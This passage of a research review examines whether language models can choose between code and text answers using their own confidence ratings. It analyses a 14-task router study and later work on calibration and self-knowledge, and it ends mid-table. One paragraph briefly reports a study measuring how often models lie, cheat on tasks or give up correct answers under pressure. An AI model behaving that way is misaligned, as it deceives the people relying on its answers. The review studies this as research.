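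The likely explanation is that these programs, like GPT-3.5's better ones, searched for a solution instead of only checking a guess. GPT-4o solved 87% of the games for which it wrote code, about the same as with the AutoGen prompt, which suggests that it was writing the same kind of program. It answered the other 32% of games in text and got about a fifth of them right. Choosing text for those games probably lowered the score, by around 20 points if its programs would have done as well on them, even though this was the task where self-estimation gained the most.

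Self-estimated confidence raises GPT-4o's normalised average by 6.6 points over always using code. Based on the tables, the game of 24 contributes (66 − 5) / 88 / 14, or about 5.0 points, of that gain, where 88% is the best result on the game. Perfect choices between the fixed-mode answers would have contributed at most (28 − 5) / 88 / 14, or 1.9 points, so at least 3.1 points of the gain must have come from better answers. If GPT-4o had instead sent the same 68% of games to code at random and kept the success rates of the fixed modes, it would have solved about 11%, and better answers would account for around 4.5 of the 6.6 points.

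Without the game of 24, the normalised averages over the remaining 13 tasks are about 88.0 for self-estimation, 86.3 for always code and 84.3 for always text. The gain over always code is 1.6 points when calculated from the unrounded averages. Its standard error would be a little over one point if each task had 300 independent trials, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

Still, GPT-4o's choices partly followed which mode worked better. It used code for at least 79% of questions on the three tasks where code was far better, and for very few on Blocksworld, Web of Lies and geometry, where text was better. The game of 24 also fits this pattern. Code scored lower than text there when each mode was fixed, but it was much better than text with the programs GPT-4o wrote under this prompt. Dates were an exception, because GPT-4o answered 43% of those questions in code even though text was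 better by 24 points.

Most of this information was about types of task. Leaving out the game of 24, there are 11 tasks with a split. If GPT-4o had used code for the same share of questions within each of these tasks but picked the questions at random, it would have averaged 81.0%, based on the success rates of the fixed modes. Always using code averaged 78.3%, and GPT-4o's actual average was 81.5%. So about 2.7 points of its gain over always using code are consistent with sending the right types of task to code, and only half a point with choosing well between questions of the same type. This calculation is rough because the prompt also changed the answers, but there is little sign that GPT-4o could tell which particular date or geometry question needed a program.

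If GPT-4o had used whichever fixed mode scored higher on each task, its plain average over the 13 tasks would have been 78.4%, compared with 73.5% for self-estimation and 71.4% for always using code. Self-estimation therefore gained about two of the seven points available over always using code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-estimation, because the fixed rule is based on the same results it is tested on and requires running both modes on each task beforehand. Self-estimation needs no such trial, which would be an advantage on a new kind of task.

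### The prompt changed the answers as well as the choices

The formulas for the gain from routing assume that asking for confidence doesn't change the answers in each mode. This experiment violated that assumption badly in both directions.

Claude's results on the game of 24 are the clearest example of a difference that choice of mode can't explain. Claude answered every game in code under both prompts, but solved 69% with the self-estimate prompt and 4% with the always-code instruction. This task alone adds 6.7 points to Claude's normalised average relative to always using code. Without it, the self-estimate prompt trails always using code by about 13 points instead of 5.3.

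The self-estimate prompt made other programs worse. Mixtral solved every multiplication problem when told to use code, but under the self-estimate prompt only 57% of its multiplication programs were correct. On path planning, GPT-4o-mini scored 58% when told to use code and 21% when told to use text. Under the self-estimate prompt, it chose code for 91% of the questions, but only 37% of those programs gave a correct answer, and its overall score was also 37%. Path planning would look like one of its best tasks if we counted only how often it picked the better mode.

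Text answers can be checked in a similar way, using tasks on which a model wrote no code under the self-estimate prompt. On those tasks, any difference from always using text comes from the prompt or from chance. The average change was −4 points for GPT-4o-mini (eight tasks), −12 for GPT-3.5 (seven) and −8 for Mixtral (six). GPT-3.5 fell from 67% to 40% on Web of Lies, and Mixtral from 41% to 12% on logical deduction. The long instructions may have distracted these weaker models, or the models may have put their effort into scores and reasons instead of the problem. The always-text baseline may also have had an advantage, because the team's published example of its prompt, from BoxLift, asks for careful step-by-step analysis.

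Models told to always use code sometimes answered in text. GPT-4o did so on 93% of the Blocksworld questions, so its "always code" score on that task is mostly a text score. o1-preview did so on 30% of the Game of 24 questions. These cases are too few to change the ranking of the averages.

*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, treats the choice of mode and the quality of the code as separate difficulties. Models find it hard to judge whether code or text is simpler, and when they do write code, it often just states an answer they have already reached in prose. Self-estimate Score was meant to address the choice of mode, but on the game of 24 it seems to have mainly improved the code. The paper does not measure the two effects separately.

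A fair test would have used the same long prompt in three versions: one that required code, one that required text and one that let the model choose. The first two would show how the wording affects the answers, and the third would show what choosing adds. Chen and colleagues compared alternative wordings of the AutoGen prompt and of the always-code instruction. Rewording the always-code instruction changed the average by less than two points. They published no such comparison for the self-estimate prompt.

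### Why the o1-preview result matters

Chen and colleagues state that self-estimation works better for more capable models. Five of the six models fit this pattern. Relative to always using code, the normalised score changed by +6.6 points for GPT-4o, −0.9 for GPT-4o-mini, −5.3 for Claude 3 Sonnet, −8.9 for GPT-3.5 and −20.1 for Mixtral, which is roughly the order of their abilities. But part of the pattern is unrelated to self-knowledge, because the prompt also made the weaker models' answers worse.

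o1-preview doesn't fit at all. It was the strongest of the six models at this kind of reasoning, and it lost 18.0 points relative to always using code, almost as much as Mixtral. It also lost 6.7 points relative to always using text (before rounding).

GPT-4o also did the five tasks given to o1-preview, so the two models can be compared directly, without a difference in task difficulty. On plain averages over the five, GPT-4o scored 49.2% with self-estimation, 41.2% with text and 36.6% with code, while o1-preview scored 58.4%, 63.6% and 73.7% respectively. Self-estimation therefore scored 12.6 points higher than code for GPT-4o and 15.3 points lower for o1-preview.

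GPT-4o's advantage from self-estimation again depends on the game of 24. On the other four tasks, its scores were practically the same with self-estimation (45.0%), text (45.8%) and code (44.5%). o1-preview didn't need a special prompt to write good programs for the game. It solved 82% when told to use code, compared with GPT-4o's 5%, so a prompt that happened to improve the code had much less room to raise its score.

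Some of o1-preview's choices between code and text look poor. It used code for only 4% of Game of 24 questions and scored 63%, compared with 69% when it always used text and 82% when it always used code. On BoxLift it scored 38%, compared with 56% for text and 86% for code. The share of BoxLift questions answered in each mode isn't given, but choosing alone could lower the score that far below both fixed modes only if the model regularly picked the mode that would fail on that particular question. A change in the answers themselves seems more likely. On BoxNet and Blocksworld, self-estimation beat both fixed modes by about one point.

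The claimed trend fails for the model on which it should have been clearest, though five tasks and one model are not enough to show that stronger models choose worse.

### The missing scores

The prompt asked every model for two scores per question, which would amount to thousands of pairs. These would have been the most useful data in the experiment, but the paper doesn't report them. They aren't on Chen and colleagues' project page or on the *CodeSteer* release page, which covers both papers. According to the follow-up paper, the 14-task study did not release its full datasets or its complete code for generating questions.

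Without the scores, nobody can calculate calibration or overconfidence for code or text, or AUROC within either mode. Nor can anyone check how often a model disregarded its own scores, or how often the rule about close scores determined the choice. The experiment measured what models did after being asked about their confidence. Chen and colleagues infer that models are overconfident in text from the models' failure to use code. That inference is reasonable for multiplication, but a model may also avoid code out of habit or because the prompt favours text.

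The results also don't pair the methods' answers to each question, so it is unclear how many questions only code or only text would have solved, except on tasks where one mode solved every question. Calculating concordance would require both the paired answers and the missing scores.

Some of these failures might have been easy to fix, depending on the scores. If GPT-4o-mini had typically given both code and text an 8 on letter questions, changing the rule to favour code would have raised its result from 51% to nearly 100%. If it had given code a 3 and text a 9, no sensible rule would have helped. The published results fit both cases equally well.

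Nobody appears to have rerun the self-estimate prompt on models from 2025 or 2026. The follow-up paper reused most of the earlier methods as baselines on a larger set of 37 tasks, but it left out Self-estimate Score and included a separately trained chooser instead.

The closest later method, from *Once Upon an Input* (2025), asks the model for ten ratings of a question, such as how likely it is that simple code can express the solution, that a first attempt will run without debugging, and that code will be more reliable than written reasoning. A small logistic classifier then weighs the ratings and decides, in place of the model, whether to write a program or reason in words. The classifier can learn to correct a steady bias towards text, which the fixed rule about close scores could only reinforce. Because the classifier makes the choice, the results can't show whether newer models would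 choose better with the 2024 prompt.

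## What a model's stated confidence tracks

Without the confidence scores from the 14-task test, the best evidence on what such scores reflect comes from studies that didn't involve choosing between code and text. In those studies, stated confidence falls as tasks get harder, but not by enough. There is little sign that it reflects anything specific to the model. How much this matters for choosing between code and text depends on how often the better choice differs between models.

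### Two quantities from 2022

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The team, at Anthropic, used models that are now long out of date, with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of their experiments used models trained only to continue text, with no further training as assistants.

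They separated two quantities. The first, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer being correct. The model answered a question, then saw the question again with its own answer and had to pick "(A) True" or "(B) False". They used the probability the model gave to option A as its confidence, rather than asking it to state a number. This confidence, measured after the model had answered, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples, but became reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples in the prompt.

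P(IK), short for "I know", is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has an answer. The team sampled 30 answers to each question, counted how many were right, and trained an extra output on the model to predict that share from the question alone. P(IK) therefore resembles a hidden-state probe more than a stated confidence. The team also tried training the model to give its confidence in words, from 0% to 100%, but saw no major gains in early experiments and kept using the extra output. So the 2022 results on confidence before answering don't cover the kind self-routing uses, which the model states when asked.

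The team then tested P(IK) on kinds of task it had not been trained on. The table gives its AUROC for the largest model. The last column shows results after training on the tasks in the first four rows, so the school word problems were new in both cases.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
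| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A predictor trained only on trivia could still partly predict which Python functions the model would get right. Its calibration generalized less well. It was underconfident on most new tasks, and on the passages it gave everything low scores.

Comparing a model's confidence in code with its confidence in text may be misleading, because the gap between confidence and accuracy may differ between the two.

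### Confidence moves less than difficulty does

More recent models are still overconfident on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study, with the main analyses chosen in advance. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

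These question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the team built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The model is told a person's sex and current age, and guesses their age at death. It also estimates the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual chance. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%.

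Between these two extremes, the actual chance rises by 82 points but stated confidence rises by only 46, or 0.56 points for each point of real change. If a model compressed its scores for code and text in the same way, a 20-point advantage for code would look like about 11 points, roughly one step on the 0-to-10 scale in Chen and colleagues' prompt. Code would still score higher, but the prompt's rule about close scores could then favour text.

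Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows as LifeEval questions get harder, and found that models varied widely. A slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all. Claude 3 Haiku's slope was 0.996 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.092. Stated confidence correlated with the actual chance of being correct at 0.94 on average for the five models sold as reasoning models and at 0.48 for the other six.

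How likely an 80-year-old man is to die within a given range of years is a fact about the population. A model that remembers the life tables can calculate it without knowing anything about itself, so the 0.94 is not evidence of self-knowledge. The models also reasoned step by step and gave their confidence along with the answer rather than in advance.

### Confidence in predicting what code does

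Predicting a program's behaviour without running it is a task closer to the choice between code and text. In *Open the Oyster*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave six models this kind of task and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage (this Wang is not the one who wrote the router study). One benchmark has 800 short Python functions. The model sees a function and its input and has to work out the output, which an interpreter would produce at once.

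The paper's "expected calibration error" is the average gap between the model's confidence and the outcome on each question, counted as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The usual measure groups questions by confidence first. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 70% to every question would score 0.42, so the score can't be read as a measure of calibration. But together with the paper's other two measures, it can be used to estimate average confidence and accuracy.

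Call this average gap M. The Brier score B is the average of the squared gaps. The third measure, the performance score PS, compares B with c(1 − c), where c is average confidence. So:

c(1 − c) = B / (1 − PS)

accuracy ≈ (c − M) / (2c − 1)

The equation for c has two solutions, and the higher one is the sensible choice here. The accuracy formula assumes that confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right. If models are more confident when they are right, their true accuracy is somewhat lower. For predicting outputs on the 800 functions, the results are:

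| Model | Average confidence | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 46% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79% | 37% |

Accuracy varies by about 61 points across the models, but confidence varies by only 19. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of these models that the study classes as a reasoning model, looks well calibrated, mainly because it was nearly always right and nearly always sure. When it had to predict which line of a program would run next, its confidence by the same calculation was 93% and its accuracy was about 75%.

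These figures may help explain why GPT-3.5 hardly ever chose code in the 14-task test. A model that is 93% confident but 46% accurate when it works out the result of code without running it is clearly overconfident in text. The evidence is indirect, because the tasks were different and the model stated its confidence along with its answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence by telling each model to imagine that its answer was wrong and then give a new percentage. This lowered GPT-3.5's Brier score for predicting the next line from 0.764 to 0.415, still worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. When Qwen3-32B predicted whether a given line would run, its confidence fell from about 93% to 53%, although it was right about 96% of the time. The prompt seems to lower confidence whether or not it was too high.

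### Asking about effort or skill

Confidence may be the wrong thing to ask a model about. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, including coding, mathematics and science. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It also rated its effort, ability and understanding, and three emotional qualities, such as how pleasant the task was.

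Ratings of effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best single rating had a higher AUROC than confidence by 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 points for open ones. On the hard tasks, the differences were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These figures slightly overstate the advantage, because the best of seven ratings was chosen for each model using the same answers it was scored on. However, effort was the best rating so often that chance is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

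Effort worked best on tasks that need reasoning, while ability and confidence worked better on recall. This makes sense because a model can produce a wrong fact with as little effort as a right one.

Models gave all these ratings after answering. In a separate experiment on the hard tasks, they had to reflect before answering and could decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. On the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right after reflecting on confidence, 39.4% after reflecting on effort, and 41.5% after reflecting on confidence, effort and ability together. GPT-5.2 mini did about equally well whether the prompt mentioned confidence (45.6%) or effort (45.7%), so the value of asking about effort in advance depends on the model.

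Estimated effort might help in choosing between code and text because it can differ between them on the same question. Multiplying two long numbers takes many steps in words but one line in Python, and a model can estimate that difference without much information about its own weaknesses. But the mode that takes less effort can be the wrong choice, as with GPT-4o's short program for Jane's date puzzle, which ignored the 176 days. Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't compare modes, so it is an open question whether effort ratings would be a good way to choose between them.

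*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) found that models' ratings of their own skill at a type of task are unreliable. Reliable ratings would be useful for choosing between code and text, because asking once for each type of task would take even less computation, and most of what GPT-4o got right in the 14-task test was which types to send to code. The researchers gave four models a description of a dataset and of what the model would have to predict, such as whether a flight would be late. The models rated their skill from 1 to 5, rated it from 0 to 1, or predicted their own score. Across 31 datasets, GPT-4o's ratings had some correlation with its performance, but those of GPT-4o-mini and two smaller open models had none.

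The models' predictions on the data were a better guide to performance. A model usually did well when its predictions varied widely across a dataset's rows and badly when they were nearly the same for every row. This spread explained 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance across datasets and 27.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Measuring it requires a trial run but doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

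The contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini matches the 14-task test, where GPT-4o also made the better choices. With only two models and such different tasks, this may be a coincidence. Ren and colleagues also found a reason that descriptions are a poor guide. When they had the models predict other columns of the same datasets, only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's performance was between datasets. The rest was between different questions about the same data, so knowing that a model is good with, say, medical records is little help in predicting how well it will answer the next question about them.

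### Whose ability does the number describe?

A model's confidence score can predict its failures without reflecting any self-knowledge. Questions that are hard for one language model are mostly hard for others, so a score that tracked only how hard a question is for language models in general might still reach a good AUROC. But a score that tracks only difficulty would not help the model choose between code and text.

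To choose well, the model also has to know which mode suits the question. Let D be its chance of success in code minus its chance in text. This can be split into two parts:

D = G + S

G is the average difference for comparable models, and S is how far this model departs from that average. A model with only general knowledge can at best estimate G. Choosing by G is correct whenever G and D have the same sign, and wrong when S has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude than G.

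BoxLift shows how this can happen. Code was 27 points worse than text for GPT-4o and 30 points better for o1-preview. If these were the only two models, G would be 1.5 points in favour of code, while S would be 28.5 points in favour of text for GPT-4o and 28.5 points in favour of code for o1-preview. General knowledge would be almost useless, and GPT-4o would wrongly choose code if it followed it.

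In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might be measuring general difficulty. To check, they took two models of the same size and design, trained on different data, and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on model A's. P(IK) therefore partly reflected each model's own strengths, but the gap was only about six points. Routing between the two models could affect accuracy only on questions like these, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

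The team then trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted model A's results as well as model A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A was slightly worse than model B at predicting model B's results (0.846 against 0.872).

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this on 20 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using stated confidence instead of a trained output. Before attempting each question, the model said yes or no when asked whether it could answer it. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

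Moran and Whiting's main test compares two models on the same questions. When one expresses confidence and the other doesn't, the first should be more likely to succeed where the second fails. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 if confidence and success are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The average over all pairs was close to zero on all three sets of questions: 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. This is close to a test of between-mode ranking, with two models in place of two modes.

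Even these small values overstate how well the models can judge individual questions. If a weak model answers "no" more often than a strong one, the pair will look well calibrated even if neither can distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

On MATH, it came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. The reasoning models often solved the problem while predicting whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they want to know whether a model can assess an ability without using it. For routing, the compute needed to get the information matters more than its source. A model that solves the problem in words to find out whether it can has already used the compute for the text answer, and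 the attempt gives little information about whether its program would work.

They also asked individual models the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a finer score. In six of seven comparisons, the average of all the models' answers predicted a model's success better than its own score did, and the seventh was practically a tie. On scientific programming, Llama 3.1 70B's own score had an AUROC of 0.590, compared with 0.657 for the average. This is weaker evidence than the test on pairs, because averaging cancels out individual models' errors, so the average could predict better even if a model's own score contained some information specific to that model.

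The yes-or-no format is also a limitation. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure would both answer yes, so the test on pairs can't detect the difference. Scores from 0 to 10, like those in Chen and colleagues' prompt, might contain more information.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found a similar pattern in how models describe their own behaviour. They measured how often 12 models did things such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, lying or cheating on a task. Each model then saw the exact test items and predicted its own rates. On average, the predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with the model's own (0.27). Asking what capable AI agents in general would do predicted a model's behaviour about as well as asking the model about itself.

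Most of this concerns how models tend to behave, not how well they do tasks. A model could be wrong about whether it gives in to pressure and still know whether it can multiply. One of the nine evaluations, Capability, did measure how well models do in different subjects. But the same subjects were largely hard for all of them, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. Because the models differed so little, their failure to predict those differences is only weak evidence against self-knowledge.

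The effort ratings, by contrast, give slight evidence that a model's self-reports reflect the model as well as the task. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models report less effort on the same tasks. Ratings of effort and ability also kept most of their predictive value after the team controlled for difficulty ratings from an outside source. Neither result is conclusive. A larger model could report less effort on every task without knowing which questions it will fail, and because outside difficulty ratings are imperfect, the remaining predictive value may still come from general difficulty. The models also gave their ratings after seeing their own answers.

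### Is general knowledge enough?

The best reply to this argument is that choosing between code and text may need very little self-knowledge. Almost any language model does better at long multiplication and counting letters with code than with text. For the multiplications in the 14-task test, the general rule that language models are bad at arithmetic and computers are good at it would have given the right choice every time. On this view, GPT-4o-mini's failure to use code for counting letters had little to do with self-knowledge, because a general fact about language models would have been enough.

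The Capability results support this reply. Other models' average measured performance predicted how a given model would do across subjects, with a correlation of 0.83. If the advantage of code is as similar across models as the difficulty of school subjects, G will usually be much larger than S, and general knowledge will usually be enough to pick the right mode.

Models' statements about themselves or about AI in general are a much poorer guide than those measurements. On Capability, models that saw the exact items predicted their own performance with a correlation of 0.43, and the correlation was 0.40 when the question was about AI agents in general. Moran and Whiting found that the models' shared sense of difficulty was most accurate on questions that nearly all of them got right or nearly all got wrong. When they removed those questions, its correlation with actual difficulty fell from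 0.59 to 0.23 on general knowledge and from 0.21 to zero on MATH. Long multiplication in text may well be a task on which nearly all models succeed or nearly all fail, but date puzzles and BoxLift are less likely to be.

General knowledge can also be out of date. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn about AI behaviour from text about AI assistants, which mostly describes earlier systems. GPT-5 rarely needs code for long multiplication at its maximal reasoning setting, but advice to use it is still safe because the only downside is running an unnecessary program. On tasks where the better mode has changed with newer models, outdated advice would lower accuracy.

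A record of past results would help with this, and another model could read it instead. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured behaviour in other situations, the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19. A separate model that read the same records reached 0.28.

None of these studies compared a model's confidence in code with its confidence in text on the same question. A direct test could collect one model's scores for both modes and use them to choose modes for that model and for a second one. If the scores worked equally well for the two models, they would reflect general knowledge rather than knowledge specific to the first model. Comparing these choices with always using code would show whether choosing by score was better.

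## Whether more capable models judge themselves better

Newer models have replaced most of those in these tests, so the poor results might not apply to current models. A more capable model might be less overconfident, better at telling which tasks it will solve and which it will fail, or better at choosing between code and text. These improvements are separate, and the evidence is strongest for lower overconfidence, which matters least for choosing between code and text.

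### Lower overconfidence without more self-knowledge

A model that reports 90% confidence on every task is overconfident by 40 points if it solves half of them. If a later version still reports 90% on every task but solves 85%, it is overconfident by only 5 points, although it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. On harder tasks, of which it solves half, it is again overconfident by 40 points.

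Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found almost exactly this in eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models gave a confidence with each answer to multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers reflect common misconceptions. Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets. Within each model family, accuracy rose with size, and calibration error fell as accuracy rose.

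| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Science | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Science | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| Gemma 3 12B | TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Science | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Science | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 |

Calibration error on the science questions fell by 90% from the smallest Gemma model to the largest, but AUROC stayed near chance. The largest Gemma was badly calibrated on TruthfulQA, where it made more mistakes. Qwen's AUROC rose with size, so larger models can better separate their right answers from their wrong ones, but the improvement was small compared with the change in calibration.

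Average overconfidence is also easy to remove without changing the model. Shen fitted a standard two-parameter correction to 200 questions, which cut the smallest Gemma's calibration error on science from 0.687 to 0.030. Shen also proves that such a correction leaves AUROC unchanged, because it never changes the order of the scores. Since even a very weak model can be made well calibrated this way, good calibration in a strong model is little evidence of self-knowledge.

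Larger models aren't always less overconfident. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examined Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters after self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Average confidence was near 100% at every size. When the training was modified, confidence rose and fell with actual accuracy.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues more generally that making models more capable won't fix their calibration. It cites a finding that, as they generate text, models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters accumulate errors at about the same rate. This finding seems to concern the probabilities models give to successive words, so it is compatible with Shen's result, which concerns stated confidence.

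### The Code Interpreter experiment of 2024

In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported a case in which a more capable model chose worse between code and text. They gave three OpenAI models access to Code Interpreter, the company's tool for running Python, and let each model decide when to use it. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, and got both right. For numbers in between, it often answered in text and made mistakes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code as soon as the numbers were slightly larger.

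| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, solved | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication, answered in code | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Game of 24, solved | 18% | 62% | 92% |
| Game of 24, answered in code | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Every multiplication program gave the right answer, so all of GPT-4o's errors came from the 23% of questions it answered in text. It got fewer than a third of those right. Chen and colleagues call the pattern inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse, and attribute it to overconfidence in text.

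But they inferred the overconfidence from the models' choices, and no model stated its confidence in this experiment. The same team's other results also make the explanation doubtful. Under the self-estimate prompt, without Code Interpreter, the order reversed. GPT-4o used code the most for multiplication, and it used code for 68% of the games of 24, compared with 3% for each of the other two. If larger models simply had more confidence in their text answers, GPT-4o should have used code least under both prompts.

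Small changes in wording also reversed the ranking. When the team kept Code Interpreter but added an instruction to use code, GPT-4o's score on the game of 24 rose from 18% to 63% and GPT-4o-mini's from 62% to 83%. GPT-3.5's score fell from 92% to 6%. It still answered every game in code, but its programs no longer searched for solutions. The choice between code and text also can't explain why GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o-mini without the instruction, because both models always used code. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's confidence in text led it to write programs that only checked its guesses, but a habit learned in training would produce the same programs.

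GPT-4o used less code overall, averaging 42% of questions across the 12 tasks for which the paper reports code and text answers separately, compared with 67% for GPT-4o-mini and 65% for GPT-3.5. This was often the better choice. GPT-4o answered every logical deduction question in text, which scored 12 points higher than code for that model. GPT-4o-mini answered every date question in code, although it scored 28 points higher when restricted to text than when restricted to code. But on school word problems with large numbers, GPT-4o used code for 84% of questions and GPT-4o-mini for none, the opposite of what we would expect if GPT-4o were more confident in text.

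A more likely explanation is that OpenAI trained the models differently to use the tool, for example by giving one of them more examples of short calculations done without it. Nothing in the published data tests this. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4o on only these two of the 14 tasks. With Code Interpreter, the unweighted averages across all 14 tasks were 69% for GPT-4o, 64% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5.

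### Asking for confidence before the attempt

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published a more direct test. They asked models for their confidence and compared several generations of Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their three experiments were all on programming, and none involved a choice between code and text.

The first used the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, a model estimated its percentage chance of success in a single attempt. The prompt included an instruction not to solve the problem yet and a warning that a later failure would be a very costly mistake. The model then attempted the task in a separate conversation. Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

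Only the Claude family judged itself better as capability increased, which the team measured by the average score on four benchmarks, including BigCodeBench itself. Overconfidence fell with each more capable Claude model, and AUROC appeared to rise. The rise in AUROC is more interesting because a model that reports the same confidence for every task can't raise its AUROC just by solving more tasks. But the Claude models started low, and most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure.

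In the second experiment, the model played a contractor and received nine offers in a row, each to write a Python function for $1, with a $1 penalty for incorrect code. For each offer, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Its earlier decisions and their outcomes remained in the conversation. The team ran 512 of these sequences and chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them.

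Let h be the share of solvable contracts the model accepts and m the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. Then:

Expected profit per contract = 0.5 × h − 0.5 × m dollars

A model that accepts every contract (h = m = 1) makes no profit, and neither does one that declines every contract (h = m = 0). A perfect judge would earn 50 cents per contract. A model that accepted 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones would earn 20 cents per contract.

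A model can therefore earn more without getting better at telling which tasks it will solve, by accepting only contracts for which it estimates a higher chance of success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of the offers, and its profit rose, but its AUROC didn't improve. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50% even after they had seen themselves fail on about half of the tasks.

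The design can't show whether a model knows its own abilities. The team drew the solvable contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved, and the unsolvable ones from 193 that they had all failed. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the team replaced the tasks that didn't fit. To tell the two groups apart, a model only needs to know which programming tasks are hard for language models in general.

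The models' decisions mostly followed from their inflated estimates and were roughly rational given them. In an appendix, the team looked for the stated chance of success above which each model accepted a contract, separately for each level of profit so far. These thresholds predicted nearly all of the decisions. Someone indifferent to risk would accept a contract above 50%, but the models' thresholds were higher, so a modest drop in confidence led some of them to decline many more contracts.

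If the same were true of code and text, better estimates alone would produce better choices. But the contract prompt required the estimate and the decision on the same line, so having just written 85% would naturally lead a model to continue with "yes". A model deciding whether to use a tool usually hasn't written an estimate first.

In the third experiment, models repaired real software from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test, and gave a new estimate of their chance of success after each one. Only four of the ten models or settings distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but then rose slowly on tasks they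 went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models that solved more tasks were typically no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

### More recent models on harder software tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Before the attempt, a second copy of the model estimated the chance of success after reading the code and its history, without being able to run or change anything. Another copy estimated it after seeing the finished solution.

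| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
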